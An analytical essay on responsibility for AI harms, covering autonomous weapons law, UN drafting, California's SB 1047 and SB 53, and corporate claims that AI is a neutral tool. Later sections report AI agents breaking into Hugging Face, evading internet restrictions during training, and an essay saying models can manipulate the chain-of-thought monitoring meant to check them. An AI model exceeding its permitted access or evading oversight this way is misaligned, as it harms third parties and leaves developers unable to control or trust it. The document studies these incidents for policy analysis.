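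Sparrow adds a moral premise: a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks armies owe at least this much to the people they kill, and concludes that they should give up autonomous weapons. Matthias had described a similar gap in responsibility three years earlier, but thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic.

One reply is that the list omits the state. Under the principles of state responsibility that the American commentaries set out, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons. Unlike a commander, a state can always pay compensation, and it can be held responsible without proof that it felt guilt. If an army sent Sparrow's aircraft into battle knowing that it might kill prisoners, the state could not escape responsibility by showing that no particular officer had ordered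 the bombing.

The reply is a good answer to an army that blames the machine, but it works less well for the drilling rig. A state is responsible only for wrongful acts, and on the American reading an unforeseen malfunction is not one. State responsibility therefore tends to disappear in the same cases as the commander's, when an army can say that nobody could have known.

States could fix this by adopting a rule for autonomous weapons like the one in a 1972 convention on space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. A similar rule would compensate the families in the valley without an argument about what the commander knew. It would resemble the strict liability that Europe applies to defective products. The expert group's December 2025 draft contains no such rule, and governments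 at war would probably resist one strongly.

Sparrow wants someone to bear moral responsibility, so compensation alone would not satisfy him. That demand seems too strong if it covers every death. Artillery shells have always had faulty fuses, and few people think that using artillery is wrong merely because a fuse can fail when nobody is at fault. Sparrow can answer that a fuse does not choose its victims for reasons, but software that confuses a rig with a launcher does not do so in any comparable sense either. His argument is more convincing against the aircraft he imagined, which pursues its own aims, than against a drone that recognises targets badly.

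A second reply is that armies have duties before the battle. The United States wants developers to test autonomous weapons so that they "perform as anticipated", and wants trained operators and clear controls. An army that takes these duties seriously will have fewer surprises. After one, investigators can ask whether a better test would have revealed the problem and, in the valley case, why nobody photographed the local trucks.

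The United States and six allies, including Britain and Japan, have drafted an article that seems to address Sparrow's argument directly. It would forbid designing autonomous weapons to conduct attacks "that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators" using them. This is attractive because it makes a responsibility gap a reason to reject a weapon, but it covers only weapons *designed* to make such attacks, and hardly anyone creates a responsibility gap on purpose. The gaps that worried Matthias and Sparrow were side effects of building a machine that learns.

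It also matters whether the duties are legally binding. The United States reviews the legality of its new weapons but calls such reviews good practice. It has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires them, and it denies that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, makes them compulsory. It says a commander must still show due diligence when she relies on a weapon, considering its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency. But the commander is at the end of the process and usually has to trust the test results she receives.

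The American standard at least avoids making the commander a moral crumple zone, because it does not blame her for what she could not know. Any answer to Sparrow must therefore rely mainly on the duties of the people who build, test and buy the weapon. Treaty supporters want to write those duties into law.

### From "judgement and control" to the September report

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was a provisional compromise. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". It repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and added that states must ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command.

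The draft also described what control could involve. States should limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission, including by learning during use, without human intervention. This last measure would keep armies from using something like Sparrow's aircraft, and it is a better response to the argument than a general statement about accountability.

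The commander in the valley had already limited the drone's targets, area and flying time, so those measures would not have saved the drillers, but the draft's call for realistic testing might have. The draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood what a weapon could and could not do in the conditions they expected. A state that had accepted this would find it harder to excuse a test without local vehicles. However, the draft used "should" rather than "must" for most of these measures.

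By July 2026 the draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects, but it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Red Cross asked states to keep this requirement, but American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours of talks and deleted wording that required "predictable and reliable" operation, according to Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. Yu was summarising a Washington Post investigation, which relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

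Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) records that the group adopted its report the next day.

The deletion is awkward for the United States, whose defence of autonomous weapons depends on their reliability. A government can value reliability and still refuse to be bound by an undefined word, and American lawyers may have worried about who would decide how reliable a weapon had to be. But a duty to test weapons is much less useful without a standard they have to meet. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final report still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

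The report also describes which weapons count as autonomous. A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. If military staff choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as one formation of vehicles, the group treats that as a human choice. If they give the system a category and it determines which objects to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

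The drone in the valley is therefore an autonomous weapon. The commander limited its search to launchers, but the software selected the drilling rig. Judge Lin had distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet in much the same way. No delegation in that session objected to the chair's reading.

States disagreed more openly about what the rest of the text required. Türkiye put on record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not call for constant human control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

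### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members had a chance to begin those negotiations at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law already covered the technology.

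*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the proposal shrank, though Løvold favours a treaty and parts of the account come from conversations in the corridors. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put all the plan's main provisions in square brackets to show they had not agreed on them. Under one version, the new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

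On the last night, the majority gave up the commitment to a binding protocol, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the proposed text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

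The members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". That description has some basis, because the group's previous mandate was only to produce the elements of an instrument. The Red Cross regretted that there was still no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

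Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes part of the slow progress to the belief that states' only choice is whether to negotiate a treaty. Armies could agree without a treaty on how to test target-recognition software, and this would have made the drillers safer. But a voluntary standard does not solve the problem of responsibility in the American account, because ignoring it would not in itself violate international humanitarian law.

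Løvold thinks that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them outside this convention. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, with no single state holding a veto. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way could require testing, and even compensation, but it would help the families in the valley only if the government that sent the drone had joined.

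## Regulate the use, not the technology: California's SB 1047 and American consultations since

The American officials who compared a weapon's software to rocket fuel wanted the law to govern how people use a technology, not the technology itself. In 2024 investors, trade groups and some computer scientists made the same argument, the neutrality claim, against California's SB 1047. The bill would have imposed duties on companies while they were still building their largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and people have since made the argument in Washington and other state capitals.

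### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would at first have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

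"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon, for example, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere.

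The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, and developers could not have used contracts to pass their liability to customers. The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue, but they would have kept their existing rights.

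The developer's duties extended to some copies that other people had modified. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, would have become a developer with duties of their own. (Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which is the obvious way to strip out a model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting mistake.)

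### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, gave the opponents their best-known comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024). He distinguished a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He therefore wanted regulators to examine the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. Citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Ng wrote that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

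Other opponents used similar comparisons. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business groups asked Newsom to imagine holding an engine's designer "automatically liable" for a dangerous car that someone else had built around the engine. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organisations Hugging Face and EleutherAI, compared a model to a word processor that a criminal uses to write a ransom note.

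Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, took the hardest line. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called AI models "neutral pieces of technology" and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". The firm's chief legal officer was more careful in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener (a16z, 2024), pointing out that building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. The officer also argued that SB 1047 would create new liability, because contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial loss. Together these points imply that the attacker should pay, but an attacker who causes $500 million of damage is unlikely to be able to cover it.

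Meta's objection was more practical. Meta publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and alter them. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive complaining about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and about safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks but probably can't stop someone from downloading a model and removing the refusals. Legislators dealt with part of this problem by limiting the bill's shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled.

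OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing frontier AI safely and did not argue that its models were neutral. It thought the federal government should write the rules because biological weapons and similar threats are matters of national security, but it was content to leave subjects like deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

### The supporters' reply and the veto

The supporters answered that a user doesn't have access to some of the most important facts about a model. A company that adds a chatbot to its website doesn't know what dangerous skills the developer found in testing, or how easily the safeguards can be removed. The developer can find out before anyone else is exposed. In a statement published in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), more than a hundred employees of AI companies said it was "feasible and appropriate" for their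 employers to test for severe harms.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, added that companies were developing agents able to take significant actions without human direction. They also noted that the bill did not make developers strictly liable, even for a catastrophe. The opponents' comparisons are inaccurate mainly on this point. The engine designer in the business groups' comparison pays automatically, whereas a developer under SB 1047 could defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care.

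The California committee that called AI systems tools in 2025 saw no conflict between that view and regulating their development. In its analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" Californians should expect, and cited a warning by AI company employees about losing control of autonomous systems.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that a rule covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was deployed and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, and wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

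Only the second reason resembles Ng's argument. The first supports the opposite conclusion, because if small models are dangerous too, more developers need duties. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". In vetoing the bill, he rejected its way of choosing models but not the idea of regulating developers.

### Testing the comparison

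How well the motor comparison works depends on how the developer distributes its model.

| | Electric motor | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker know how people use it? | Rarely, after the sale | Often, from its own records | Rarely |
| Can the maker prevent misuse cheaply? | Hardly at all | Partly, with refusals, monitoring and account bans | Mostly before release |
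| Can it act unprompted? | No | Yes, as an agent | Yes, as an agent |
| Can the maker recall it? | Partly, if owners respond | Yes, by switching it off | No |

A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request and can look for dangerous ones, while a motor's maker may never learn how the motor is used. OpenAI, for example, had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account before the attack.

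Ng is right that nobody knows how to make a model that can't be misused. The same is true of motors, but a motor contributes little to a guided bomb, since the bomb's builder can easily buy another. A model that gives an amateur precise instructions for a biological weapon may supply the one thing the amateur lacked. SB 1047 tried to separate these cases by excluding information that was already available. A developer that can't prevent all misuse can still prevent some, which is all that reasonable care requires.

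Midha thought models were highly unlikely to "go rogue". That prediction looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, one of the organisations behind the ransom note comparison. The agents were still in testing, so a regulator that examined only finished applications would not have examined them. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident in which a model did something no user had requested and so raised the risk of a critical harm.

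The last row of the table is the hardest for publishers of open models. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) described people using an open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbid this, but "we can never go back". Once a model's weights are public, its developer is much like a motor maker, who knows little about how the motors are used and has little power over it. It is then fairer to excuse the developer for what happens afterwards, but the decision to publish also becomes more important.

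Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can write working attacks on the pumps at water treatment plants. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A stranger removes the refusals and uses the model to wreck a city's plant, causing $600 million of damage. Under a rule that covers only uses, the city can pursue only the stranger. Under SB 1047, the question would have been whether it was reasonable to publish the model after those test results. The city never used the model and had no say in the decision to publish it.

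In American product law, the maker of a component such as a motor is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. Ng's comparison is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but few of the bill's supporters wanted that.

### Submissions on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Google argued in its submission that a model's original developer often has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses it, and proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be liable for that step. This principle is sensible and close to what the European expert group recommended, but it doesn't excuse developers in general. Developers have the most control over training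 and testing, so under Google's principle a developer should be liable when the harm comes from a dangerous skill that it found and ignored.

OpenAI asked for more, proposing a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on security and receive "liability protections" in return, including relief from state rules on frontier models. In 2024 it had instead wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Andreessen Horowitz again urged the government to punish harmful uses and leave model development alone. Anthropic's submission focused on other matters, such as government testing of models for national security risks.

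### The RISE Act and SB 53

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over its system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how it tested the system, what the system is for and where it is likely to fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

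The user-responsibility claim is relatively strong here, as it was for the lawyers who cited false cases. But suppose a radiologist uses a program that usually outperforms human doctors but misses one rare kind of tumour, a flaw the developer carelessly overlooked in testing. She follows the program, as a careful colleague would, and the patient dies. The family can't win against the radiologist, because she did nothing wrong. Ordinary negligence law would let them seek damages from the developer, but the RISE Act would bar that claim.

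California took a different course. After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues, to advise on frontier models. According to the California State Senate, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite Newsom's earlier objection to judging models by size, but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, require outside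 audits, or give victims a claim for damages.

The law regulates companies before anybody has misused anything, so it does not regulate only uses. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. But it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. It is also less demanding than SB 1047 about models that act on their own. A loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, though a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count too. A break-in that damaged only computers might therefore go unreported.

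### The liability bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This is roughly the motor argument as federal policy. The proposal would cover a stranger who uses a model to attack the water plant, but not an agent that attacks it without instructions, because no third party would have acted unlawfully. Stanciuc's report on the administration's liability plans made the same point about rogue agents.

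An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. As introduced, it would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety and transparency documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

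Illinois's SB 3444 calls for some of the same paperwork as California's SB 1047, but it would shield careless developers from liability unless they were reckless. SB 1047 would have held them liable for failing to take reasonable care. The Illinois protection would also apply only when the harm was enormous. If a careless developer's model injured three people, they could sue for negligence, but if it injured three hundred, they would have to prove recklessness. It is hard to find a principle that justifies this. The protection is presumably meant to keep a verdict after a disaster from bankrupting the company, but compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could address that without leaving the victims unpaid.

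Other legislators wanted more liability, as Representative Trahan's draft and the AI LEAD Act show. Opponents of SB 1047 had often said they would prefer a single federal standard, but by 2026 the federal proposals differed on liability at least as much as the states did.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Ng had cited, published the fullest scholarly case for treating AI like earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people and institutions must then learn to use them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because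 they had to redesign their buildings and work processes around it.

On misuse, they argue that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or a fraudster. Defences such as spam filters and secure software are therefore more reliable than the model's refusals. This improves on the motor comparison by explaining why the application is often the better place to act. The argument is weaker for the pump attacks, because hardly anyone asks for help with those for an innocent purpose, and many water plants can't quickly replace their old equipment.

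They also take the control claim more seriously than most people who call AI a tool. They think engineers and institutions have to build control, through monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. They expect companies to have good reasons to do this, because a badly controlled system is usually bad for business. But a company doesn't bear all the costs of its accidents, and the less liability it faces, the weaker that incentive becomes. An argument that relies on companies' self-interest therefore fits poorly with bills that would protect them from lawsuits.

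Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI quickly, including in serious professional work, and that systems able to do AI research themselves could improve much faster than institutions could adapt. The Hugging Face break-in adds a different problem. Slow adoption gives society time to learn from mistakes with products, but those agents caused harm before they were a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, as Khlaaf argued. That may be right, but the remedies would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, which a rule about uses doesn't cover.

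Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified that "normal" does not mean predictable. In November 2025 they published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much more general and capable kind, which would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting were worth having. SB 53 requires some transparency and reporting, but not the outside audit that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required.

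## Corporate testimony: what companies tell legislators, customers and their own safety teams

The US Senate heard the argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself well before California took up SB 1047. On 16 May 2023, a Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman, IBM chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Altman and Montgomery both called AI a tool, but they disagreed about whether the government needed an agency to license it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

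### "A tool, not a creature"

In a question about jobs, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied that people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature, which is easy to get confused". He added that it was good at tasks rather than jobs, though he expected it to automate some jobs entirely.

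This was sensible as a warning. A user who thinks a chatbot is alive may trust it too much, and Megan Garcia later alleged that the characters her son talked to had insisted they were real people.

Altman also said that people had "a great deal of control" over the tool. His sentence was garbled, so it is unclear whether he meant control over the system itself or only over how people use it. The second claim is much weaker, because people can control how they use a system without controlling what it does.

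Marcus said he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment, and complained that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world and "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) compared OpenAI's models to a phone's auto-complete function, on a much larger scale. He wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure, largely because its systems were "still human-directed" and tried to follow users' instructions. On this account, surprises come mostly from users. A company that believes this will monitor its customers closely but has less reason to monitor a model that no customer is using.

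OpenAI was aware that AI might be more than a tool. Altman mentioned in his written testimony that the Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. The centre's testing team later became METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. At the hearing, Marcus warned about AutoGPT, a program that outside developers had built soon after GPT-4's release. It could access the internet and write code, and Marcus expected "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences".

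Altman called GPT-4 a tool but also supported regulation. He suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability when companies develop and release them. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should be able to take a licence away. When Graham asked about drones that select their own targets, Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that."

Montgomery, of IBM, told the senators that "AI is just a tool" and, unlike Altman, concluded from this that Congress should regulate at "the point at which technology meets society", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and test high-risk systems for bias. She did not think the country needed an agency for AI, and when Graham pressed her on licences she conceded only "some of them potentially, yes".

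Montgomery's version of the neutrality claim is more demanding than the one Andreessen Horowitz used against SB 1047. She praised the EU's planned AI Act, which would ban some uses outright. But her approach leaves a gap during development, before anyone has chosen a use. She assured the senators that AI systems "are within our control today", and the gap would matter much less if that were always true.

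### What the witnesses said about being sued

Senator Dick Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, the liability shield for online services. Altman answered that companies like OpenAI "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, "but tool users do as well". He said the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models also bear responsibility, and that he did not yet know how the law should divide it among them all.

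Graham asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue OpenAI. Altman began to say that this was beyond his legal expertise, but when Graham persisted, Altman said that companies should have clear responsibility. Graham then pointed out that people can sue the maker of a ladder that doesn't work, and there are also standards for making ladders. Altman replied, "That's why we're agreeing with you."

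The two men were mainly discussing whether an agency should set standards, so it would be a little unfair to quote this exchange against OpenAI now that its lawyers deny that ChatGPT is a product. But Altman did not object to the comparison, and he never suggested that only users should be liable.

Montgomery said IBM had long wanted to "condition liability on a reasonable care standard". She seems to have meant online platforms, which would keep their legal protection only if they had taken reasonable care. Applied to AI developers, the standard would resemble the duty in SB 1047, and a victim would recover nothing if a careful company's system did something no one had expected.

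In an answer about accuracy labels, Altman said that users understood ChatGPT made mistakes and knew "that they need to be responsible for verifying what the models say". But he worried that they would apply less and less of their own judgement as models improved. Crash investigators call this automation complacency, and it had contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. If Altman was right, users become less reliable at catching errors as models improve, which weakens any argument that relies on them to do so.

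### Trusting adults with the tool

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. He spoke of giving adult users a lot of freedom and trusting them to be responsible with the tool. The Washington Post reported that he also warned senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI software would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology.

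Altman called OpenAI's product a tool both when he asked for licences and when he later opposed something very similar, so the description can't have been the reason for either position. Competition with China and a friendlier government are likelier explanations for the change, though neither would show that the licensing proposal had been wrong.

Trusting adults also concerns how much a company should restrict what people do, which is not what Graham had asked. A company can give a novelist great freedom and still pay for the harm its product causes. But trust matters more when no regulator has checked the model, because there are then fewer safeguards between a dangerous system and a careless user. Altman was also talking about adults, whereas six months later OpenAI cited its terms of use against the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16.

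### Selling AI as labour

On 28 October 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Washington that AI is work, not a tool. He argued that older software, such as a spreadsheet, needs a person to use it, whereas an AI system can use the spreadsheet itself.

Others had been saying similar things. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog, in *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In February Workday announced a system for managing a company's AI agents alongside its human staff, a month before its lawyers compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word. Workday did not contradict itself, since these are different products, but a customer who hears that agents are part of her workforce may reasonably wonder why the recruiting software is like a word processor. In November 2025, the month it answered the Raines' lawsuit,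 OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search".

The commercial motive is fairly clear. Companies spend far more on wages than on software, so a product that does an employee's work can sell for much more than one that helps the employee do it.

None of this implies that AI is a person, since machines such as dishwashers also do work. Huang's remark is compatible with the no-personhood claim. It is also compatible with the neutrality claim, because people can put labour to good or bad uses. But it conflicts with the user-responsibility claim, because people buy labour so they don't have to do the work themselves.

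Suppose a hotel group buys an AI agent to settle billing disputes overnight. Two clerks used to settle 160 disputes a night at six minutes each, for a total of sixteen hours' work. On its sales page, the vendor promises an agent that works like the group's best clerk, but its terms of use require the customer to review every action. Opening each bill and reading the complaint would take, say, four minutes, or almost eleven hours a night for all 160. A hotel that follows the terms therefore saves only a third of the labour it paid to replace. If a manager instead glances at each case for fifteen seconds, the review takes forty minutes, but the manager will catch very few errors. The vendor knows its customers will choose the quick glance, because it set the price on the assumption that they would save the clerks' wages.

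OpenAI has published some figures about its own use of AI labour. Fortune (2026) reports that several of its teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. The company stressed that people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A person also had to step in at least once in most of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed.

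That claim describes the control a manager has over an organisation, not the control a carpenter has over a saw. The head of a bank decides which branches to open, but not what each clerk tells a customer. Employment law was built for this kind of control, and it still makes the bank pay for the clerk's carelessness, which companies selling digital workers rarely mention.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's writing on safety changed sharply after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. On 18 August the company announced a slowdown, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model might cross the most serious threshold for hacking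 ability in the company's safety rules.

A second pause followed in September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The company suspended training, evaluation and "tool-based use" of its most capable models. "Tool-based use" presumably means letting the models operate other software, the ability Huang had used to distinguish AI from a tool.

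OpenAI stopped frontier training because the agent had crossed a boundary the company had set, even though reaching a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into another company and IANS mentions no damage. Training resumed in early October, after OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

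A halt system gives people some control, and it would have been useful in the freezer case, where an agent switched off a neighbour's cold store. But somebody has to notice the problem before ordering a halt, and a halt only controls whether the AI system runs. The control claim is that the system also does what its operator intends while it is running.

### *An Alien Mind*

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief scientist explained why the company could not promise this. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "we may be used to thinking of AI as tools", but that some agents would pursue objectives of their own and get people to help them through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. He was thinking first of agents trained to do harm, which he expected to go beyond what even their operators wanted. He predicted that the line between misuse and a system's own misconduct would blur.

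Pachocki explains that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a fairly simple step an enormous number of times and produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. He calls OpenAI's largest training runs experiments, and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company. Matthias, a philosopher, said much the same about neural networks in 2004, but his example was a hypothetical elevator.

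Pachocki distinguishes "goal alignment" from "value alignment." A system with goal alignment tries to accomplish the goal someone has set. One with value alignment holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. A hammer needs neither, and goal alignment may be nearly enough for a simple chatbot, which can only answer. But an agent can faithfully pursue its assigned goal and break into a stranger's computers along the way. Pachocki notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not try to manipulate people, but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them.

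OpenAI has mainly checked on its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they are better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything out. He describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than an earlier model, but concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

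This evidence calls for some caution, because an essay about an intellect exceeding our own also advertises the company that built it, and Khlaaf has argued that talk of autonomous models distracts from poor engineering. The pauses are better evidence than the essay because OpenAI lost time against its competitors by pausing. They also fit Khlaaf's view, since barring internet access is ordinary engineering that the company could have done earlier.

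### From safety writing to policy

The safety documents contradict Altman's 2023 testimony less directly than they seem to. Altman was describing GPT-4, which mostly answered questions, and had written that such systems were "still" human-directed, while Pachocki was describing agents three years later. The documents also do not contradict OpenAI's statement to the Illinois court in May 2026 that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, because a system can pursue an objective nobody gave it and still be unable to own property, hold a licence to practise law or pay damages.

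These examples undermine the idea that surprises come from users, because a model in training has no customer. Nobody had broken the terms of use when the agent reached the chatbot service in September, so the claim that users are responsible applied to no one. The neutrality claim has the same problem, because a law that covered only uses would have had nothing to regulate.

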